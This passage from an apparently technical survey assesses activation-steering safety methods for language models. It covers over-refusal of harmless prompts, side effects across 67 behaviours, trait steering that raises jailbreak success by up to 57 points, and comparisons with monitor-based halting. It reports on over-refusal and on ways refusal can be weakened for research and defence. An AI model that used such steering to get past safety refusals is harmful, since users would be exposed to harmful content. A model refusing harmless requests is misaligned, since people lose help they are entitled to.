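Pairing narrows the interval because the two versions usually agree. If their answers were unrelated, about 420 of the 1,000 questions would have different outcomes and the interval would be as wide as before. Sampling tokens at random adds chance disagreements, so it is better for both versions to always take the most probable token.

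A result of "no significant difference" doesn't mean the loss is small. A developer should decide before the test how large a loss would be acceptable, and claim success only if the whole interval is below that limit. With a limit of 2 points, the paired result above would fail, because the loss could be as high as 3.5 points.

### Harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one

Over-refusal is likely to be worst on prompts similar to those an intervention is meant to stop. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for this. The four methods it evaluates are all forms of steering, though the paper calls them activation patching.

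The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, removed duplicates and unsuitable items, and ran the remaining 15,314 through eight open-weight models. They narrowed down the answers using a safety classifier and a ranking by harmfulness, then picked 50 clear failures per model by hand. Every test case is therefore a request that the model answered with usable harmful content.

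For each failure, a language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants of the original request, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five are harmless requests with the same structure, and five are harmless questions that reuse the original's alarming words. For example, if the original asked how to forge a prescription without getting caught, a prompt with the same structure might ask how to renew a prescription without missing a dose, and one that reuses its words might ask what the penalty is for forging a prescription.

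Canesse and colleagues tested a constant refusal vector, the gated method CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer. AdaSteer adds a refusal vector and a second vector that counteracts it on harmless prompts, and sets the strength of both vectors separately for each prompt. The table shows averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The MMLU averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

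| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 98.4 | – |
| Constant refusal vector | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |

Choosing a method by MMLU scores alone would have led to the wrong choice for avoiding over-refusal. CAST had the smallest loss on MMLU, but it refused about twice as many harmless prompts that resemble attacks as AlphaSteer did. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, while the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. A likely reason is that CAST's gate rarely opens for exam questions but often opens for prompts that resemble an attack.

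AlphaSteer also lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points, more than one would expect from its developers' own tests, which didn't include MMLU. With AlphaSteer, Llama refused few harmless prompts that contained alarming words but many that were structured like a harmful request, so the method seems to have responded partly to phrasing.

These rankings may not hold for larger models. With AlphaSteer, Llama-4-Scout (109 billion parameters) refused the most harmful prompts (79.7 per cent) but answered the fewest harmless neighbours (74.8 per cent). With the constant vector, it refused 62.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and answered 94.5 per cent of the harmless neighbours.

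The test also counts a harmless prompt as answered whenever the response isn't a refusal, so a model that replied with nonsense would get a perfect score. Canesse and colleagues checked the refusal classifier against human labels on 202 responses and found 92.6 per cent agreement, but this check covered only refusals, not the quality of the answers. Repeating the test with neighbours written by GPT-4o left the overall ranking of the methods unchanged.

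### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Tests of knowledge and refusal don't measure other changes in a model's behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these changes for 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy, initiative and strictness of refusal. They could reliably steer between 47 and 52 of the behaviours in each of the three models they used, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

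For every behaviour they could steer, they varied the steering strength over a range that kept the text coherent and generated responses to 96 prompts. A judge model scored each response on all 67 behaviours, most on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering one behaviour on another is the average change in the second behaviour's score over the full range of strengths.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance.

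In these three models, the cosine similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several ways of computing it, although researchers often assume that directions with a high similarity will have similar effects. One reason for this weak relationship is that side effects can differ in sign depending on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict both effects. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs.

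Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They train a linear probe $r_j$ to recognise behaviour $j$ at a later layer, and fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering happens. Both use only text from the unsteered model. If $v_i$ is the steering direction for behaviour $i$, the forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

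Suppose $v_i$ is $(1, 0)$, $W$ turns it into $(0.5, 0.8)$, and the probe for refusal is $(0.2, -0.6)$. The forecast is the dot product of the last two vectors, $0.10 - 0.48 = -0.38$, so steering should weaken refusal. Using $v_i$ without applying $W$ would give $0.2$ and predict stronger refusal.

The method needs about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary responses per model, compared with roughly 128,000 steered ones for the full measurement. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. But its advantage over plain cosine similarity was only 1 to 4 percentage points on comparable cases, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the three models. The method was better at ranking a steered behaviour's side effects, though its correlation with the measured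 ranking was only 0.35 to 0.39. It also predicted effect sizes less well than simply knowing which behaviours tend to change.

Such a forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but the tests are still necessary. The measurements also depend on the judge model. When one human rater scored 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the rater and the judge agreed well enough to meet the researchers' standard on only four.

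### Steering for another trait can weaken refusal

Steering can also change refusal as a side effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They computed each vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers that did or didn't show the trait, so none of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. Without an attack template, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple templates, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

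Overlap with the refusal direction predicted much of the difference. Vectors that pointed away from that direction made attacks more successful, while those that pointed along it made them less successful. The overlap explained at least 85 per cent of the variance in five of the six models under an attack that dictates the opening of the answer, but 2 per cent in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. These regressions seem to use only about nine vectors per model, judging by the reported p-values.

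The vectors that lowered attack success also had drawbacks. One steered the models towards opposing LGBTQ rights and sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. Measuring only attack success would have made this vector look like a safety improvement.

To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the change, Li and colleagues removed it from each steering vector before using the vector, with the same projection that Arditi and colleagues had applied to activations. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. The overlap is therefore part of the cause, but a vector without it can still weaken refusal. Most of the effect must come through other directions that influence refusal, or arise when later layers process the altered activations.

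Ong and colleagues' results support the same caution. In Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal was only 0.01 to 0.24. They measured refusal without jailbreaks, so this doesn't directly contradict the strong relationship found with jailbreaks. Model size may matter too, since the relationship was also absent in the smallest model Li and colleagues tested.

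### Removing the safety cost

Since removing the known refusal direction does so little, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a direction to remove instead. (They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering.) Training looks for the direction $\hat r$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat r}\ L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e,\quad L_{\text{refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f$$

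$L_{\text{safety}}$ is high if the steered model is less likely than the original to produce refusal words on harmful prompts. $L_{\text{effect}}$ measures how far the cleaned vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts about the intended trait, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ penalises extra refusal words on harmless prompts. The weight on each constraint rises automatically while the model breaks it and falls again once the model meets it:

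$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(L - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The table shows attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven settings, six of them attacks.

| Vector used | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
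| Trained direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The improvement carried over to three kinds of attack not used in training. The cleaned vectors kept most or all of their intended effect, although in Qwen2.5-14B they lost about a quarter of it when steering towards a trait. On XSTest's harmless prompts, false refusals were at most about 4 points higher than with the original vectors.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety can be separated from the intended effect. Their results show that a vector can keep its effect without the loss of safety, but not that training isolated the one component responsible for that loss. Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without any steering, so the cleaned vectors must themselves push towards refusal. This is possible because the training objective rewards extra refusal as long as the constraints hold.

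When Li and Kasneci removed both constraints for one trait in Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. Removing only the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points.

### Minimising collateral damage

A more general approach is to reach the desired amount of steering while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, express this as a geometry problem. They scale the activation $h$ and the target direction $d$ to length one, and look for a new activation $x$ that minimises

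$$J(x) = (x - h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x - h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1,\quad d \cdot x = \alpha$$

The second constraint fixes how closely the new activation lines up with the target. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. It is estimated as the average of $h h^{\top}$ over ordinary text, so it penalizes changes more in directions where activations are usually large.

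For example, let $h = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $d = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, and suppose that the cost weights changes to the second entry nine times as heavily as changes to the others. Rotating $h$ straight towards $d$ gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$, at a cost of 0.52. The activation $(0.6, 0.57, 0.56)$ has almost the same length and alignment but a cost of only 0.43, because it leaves the second entry nearly unchanged.

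The method assumes that features correspond to directions and that the directions a model uses most are most worth protecting. The second assumption is doubtful for safety. A feature that detects medical emergencies might be active in so few texts that it adds almost nothing to $\Sigma$, but losing it could do more harm than slightly changing a common feature. A developer could add such cases to the reference text or weight them more heavily.

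Nguyen and colleagues tested the method only by steering four models away from refusal, so its effect when used as a defence is unknown. At the same steering success, accuracy was up to 20 points higher than with plain vector addition. Most of that gain probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed, because a straight rotation, which also keeps it fixed, did almost as well. Averaged over all steering strengths, the accuracies of the straight rotation and the full method differed by no more than 0.33 points in any model.

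Each of the six benchmarks had only 100 questions. At 70 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two independent runs would be nearly 13 points either way. Using the same questions and averaging over many strengths narrows the interval, but differences of a third of a point are still too small to show that the weighting helps.

### Halting as the baseline

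An intervention can improve on the unmodified model and still be a worse choice than a simpler method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) studied steering for a range of purposes. Using its default way of combining side effects into one score, it found that no steering method it tested had a better trade-off between effectiveness and side effects than just prompting the model, in either of two models.

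For harmful output, the simple alternative is to stop any response that a monitor flags. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share $h$ of attacks and refuses a share $r$ of harmless requests. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, halting leaves

$$\text{harm} = h\,(1 - d), \qquad \text{refusals of harmless requests} = r + (1 - r)\,f$$

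With $h$ at 40 per cent, $r$ at 5, $d$ at 80 and $f$ at 4, harmful answers fall to 8 per cent and 8.8 per cent of harmless requests go unanswered. An intervention has to reduce harm at least as much as halting does at the same rate of over-refusal. It also has to limit any other damage, such as lost accuracy or fluency, because halting leaves every unflagged response exactly as the model wrote it.

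To compare the two methods fairly, a developer should set the monitor's threshold so that both refuse the same share of harmless requests, then test each with attacks adapted to it. Any harmful text that users see before the monitor flags it must count against halting. Zou and colleagues matched refusal rates this way when they compared rerouting with probes, but the attackers didn't adapt their attacks to the probes.

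A gated intervention can't prevent more harm than halting the response when the same monitor flags it, since halting removes everything after the flag. It can still be worth using if it gives better replies to people the monitor flags by mistake, or to users in distress. A change that applies to every prompt can prevent harm that the monitor misses, and a permanent edit still works when someone downloads the model and runs it without a monitor.

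Canesse and colleagues didn't test halting, but their averages show how accurate a monitor would need to be to match AlphaSteer. The unmodified models refused 30.4 per cent of the harmful prompts, and AlphaSteer raised this to 79.8 per cent. A monitor would have to stop 71 per cent of the unmodified models' responses to the harmful prompts they didn't refuse, while flagging no more than 8.8 per cent of their answers to the harmless neighbours. It would avoid AlphaSteer's average loss of 7 points on MMLU.
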